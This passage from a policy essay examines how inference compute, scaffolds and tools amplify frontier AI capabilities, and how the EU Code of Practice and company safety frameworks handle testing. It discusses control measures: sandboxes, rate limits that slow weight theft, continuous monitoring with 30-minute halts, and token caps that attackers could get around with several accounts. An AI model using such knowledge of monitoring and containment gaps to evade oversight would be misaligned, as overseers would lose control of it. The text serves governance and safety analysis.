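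The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with the security firm Irregular, reports similar findings on shorter tasks. Many older models soon stopped benefiting from extra tokens because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Models released since November 2025 can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. The agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

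Each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. If the trend continued, reaching 50% would take about 650 million tokens. The average attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10 and the most expensive cost under $60, so an attempt 13 times as long should cost less than $800. That wouldn't stop a serious attacker, but it is a bigger problem for testers, who may need to run 100 tasks ten times each.

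Several short attempts can be a better use of money than one long attempt. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, a $10 attempt that succeeds 30% of the time costs about $33 per success, while a $130 attempt that succeeds 50% of the time costs $260 per success. Three of the $10 attempts, if independent, would have a 66% chance of at least one success for $30. But some tasks can only be solved with a long attempt, so testers need to vary both the length and the number of attempts.

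It is unclear how widely these results apply. The institute notes that METR's tests suggest some software engineering tasks don't benefit in the same way from very large budgets. A company therefore can't assume that the curve for cyberattacks also holds for biology or AI research.

### Why limits on training compute can miss risk

Many regulators use the amount of computation in training as a simple way to decide which models deserve close attention. Under the EU's AI Act, EU regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

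Computation that users pay for after training doesn't count towards this threshold. By Epoch AI's figures, 10^25 operations would be enough to run GPT-5 for about seven million working days. A developer could also train a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold, and then add tools and a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of ten. On the tasks where that gain applied, the model would perform like one trained with five times the threshold.

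In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the consequences depend on how companies use the extra inference compute. If they use it mainly to serve customers, training compute becomes a worse guide to what a model can do. The first human-level models might also have less impact, because each copy would be expensive to run. Publishing a model's weights would also matter somewhat less, because anyone who downloaded them would need many chips to get the best performance.

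If companies instead use inference compute to train better models, Ord finds the effects harder to predict. The results of that reasoning can then become part of the new model's weights, so every later copy benefits without repeating it.

The AI Act doesn't rely only on the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission can change the threshold, and can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its user numbers, scalability or access to tools. These powers would cover a smaller model with a powerful scaffold, but only after officials noticed it.

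The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models worry that the compute threshold will cover too many of them. They wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, but hundreds of models are estimated to pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They want the Commission to also consider thresholds based on capability. Both they and Ord can be right, because a compute threshold can cover many harmless models and still miss a dangerous system built around a smaller model.

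Training compute has the advantage that developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows in advance how much compute people will use to run the model. It seems reasonable to use training compute to choose which models to test first, but low training compute seems a poor reason to leave a model untested.

### The EU Code of Practice

The rules those experts drafted form the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies can comply with the Act in other ways. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the underlying obligations was due to begin on August 2, 2026.

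The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists sources of risk that companies have to consider. They include access to tools and physical systems, computing power that lets a model work faster, and the ability to run copies of it in parallel. Memory isn't on the list, but the list is not meant to be complete.

The chapter requires testers to elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers they are worried about could, and to give it the kind of scaffold and tools they expect users to give it. A company worried about a hostile government must therefore test more thoroughly than one worried only about a lone amateur. Testers must also have enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, but the chapter doesn't specify a number of tokens. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies'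 practices with these requirements and gives examples such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in weapons-related tests.

Companies account for the setups people will use next year mainly by adding a safety margin, which has to allow for later improvements and for tests that underestimated the model. A curve like the AI Security Institute's could help set the margin. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time at the token budget tested, each doubling of the budget adds five percentage points, and the company expects users to be spending 16 times as many tokens by its next assessment. That is four doublings, so the company should plan for a success rate of 40%.

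A company also has to update its risk assessment if new tools or more inference compute materially change what the model can do. If the company makes the change itself, it has to finish the update before releasing the change to customers. The update requirement is probably the chapter's most useful rule on amplifiers, because it can apply even when the weights stay the same. But the company decides which changes are material. The chapter also applies to model developers, while other firms build many of the scaffolds. Developers have to monitor how people use their models, but they may learn of a dangerous scaffold only after it is in use.

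### The companies' own frameworks

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company's earlier testing rules set specific numbers, including 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer below a dangerous level of capability. In October 2024 the company replaced these with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers, along with informal estimates of how much further progress would add. It explained that specific methods soon go out of date and that nobody could yet say how large the buffer should be.

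Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, relies instead on a published risk report every three to six months. Anthropic has to explain in each report why it considers the remaining risk justified, but the policy sets no minimum budget for tests. This is more flexible, and a fixed budget from 2024 would be far too small today. But outsiders can't judge a result unless Anthropic also publishes the token limits and scaffold behind it.

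One of the policy's thresholds depends on an amplifier, access to sensitive assets. It covers AI systems that have extensive access of this kind, that people rely on heavily, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and deceive people. A model could cross this threshold without further training if the company gave it more access. The threshold for automated AI research depends on cost as well as skill. One way to meet it is for models to replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost.

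OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds keep improving. OpenAI also adds safety margins and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Its highest risk level for cyberattacks explicitly concerns a model with tools, and the one for biology includes a model that could make a dangerous organism when connected to laboratory equipment. Testers therefore have to consider the model and its tools together. But like the EU's chapter, the framework doesn't specify how large a future budget testers should assume.

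Google DeepMind organizes its policy around "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In the February 2025 version, the company aimed to test models with scaffolds and other additions so that the results would cover systems people were likely to build. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google DeepMind among seven companies whose policies address elicitation. Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it an improvement but criticizes its reliance on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

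That criticism applies to some extent to all three companies. The AI Security Institute recommends publishing the limits on tokens, steps, cost and time with every result. Readers could then tell whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because the testers stopped it early. A curve showing results at several budgets would be even better.

### Limiting the amplifiers themselves

Companies can also limit an amplifier directly, whatever the tests show. The EU's chapter gives several examples, including opening a model to vetted users first, running it inside a sandbox (an environment it shouldn't be able to leave), and limiting the rate of output to make weights harder to steal. Copying one terabyte of weights takes about 12 days at a megabyte a second, but over three years at ten kilobytes a second.

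The chapter sets no maximum number of copies or maximum speed, but a developer could limit either for each customer. Limiting only one wouldn't achieve much, since 1,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second produce about the same amount as 67 copies writing 750. A cap on total tokens per day covers both, although an attacker could get around it by opening several accounts.

The main difficulty is setting a cap that stops attackers without stopping everyone else. One attempt at The Last Ones used at most 100 million tokens, while Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was producing about 19 trillion a day in October 2025. A cap low enough to prevent such an attempt would also interrupt many large programming jobs. Caps are more practical against projects that need huge fleets, or for new customers the company hasn't yet checked.

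Monitoring is less disruptive for customers but uses computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI expects its new continuous monitoring to add about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. OpenAI will halt a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Thirty minutes is quick for people, but an infection that doubles every six minutes would grow 32-fold in that time. For actions that could spread this fast, pausing the process before investigating would be safer.

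These limits, like permissions, don't bind someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own chips. Under the EU's chapter, the developer's duty to secure the weights ends once it publishes them. A developer can delay publication until it has seen how people use the model, but it can't withdraw the weights later.

After publication, the only amplifier that outsiders can easily limit is computing power. Cloud companies could check the identity of anyone who rents thousands of chips and refuse suspicious customers. By Ord's argument, these checks would help most when a model needs enormous inference compute to be dangerous. They would help much less against the attacks in the institute's tests, where even the most expensive 50-million-token attempt cost under $60. If an open model became capable of the same attacks, someone could rent enough chips for an attempt without standing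 out from ordinary customers.
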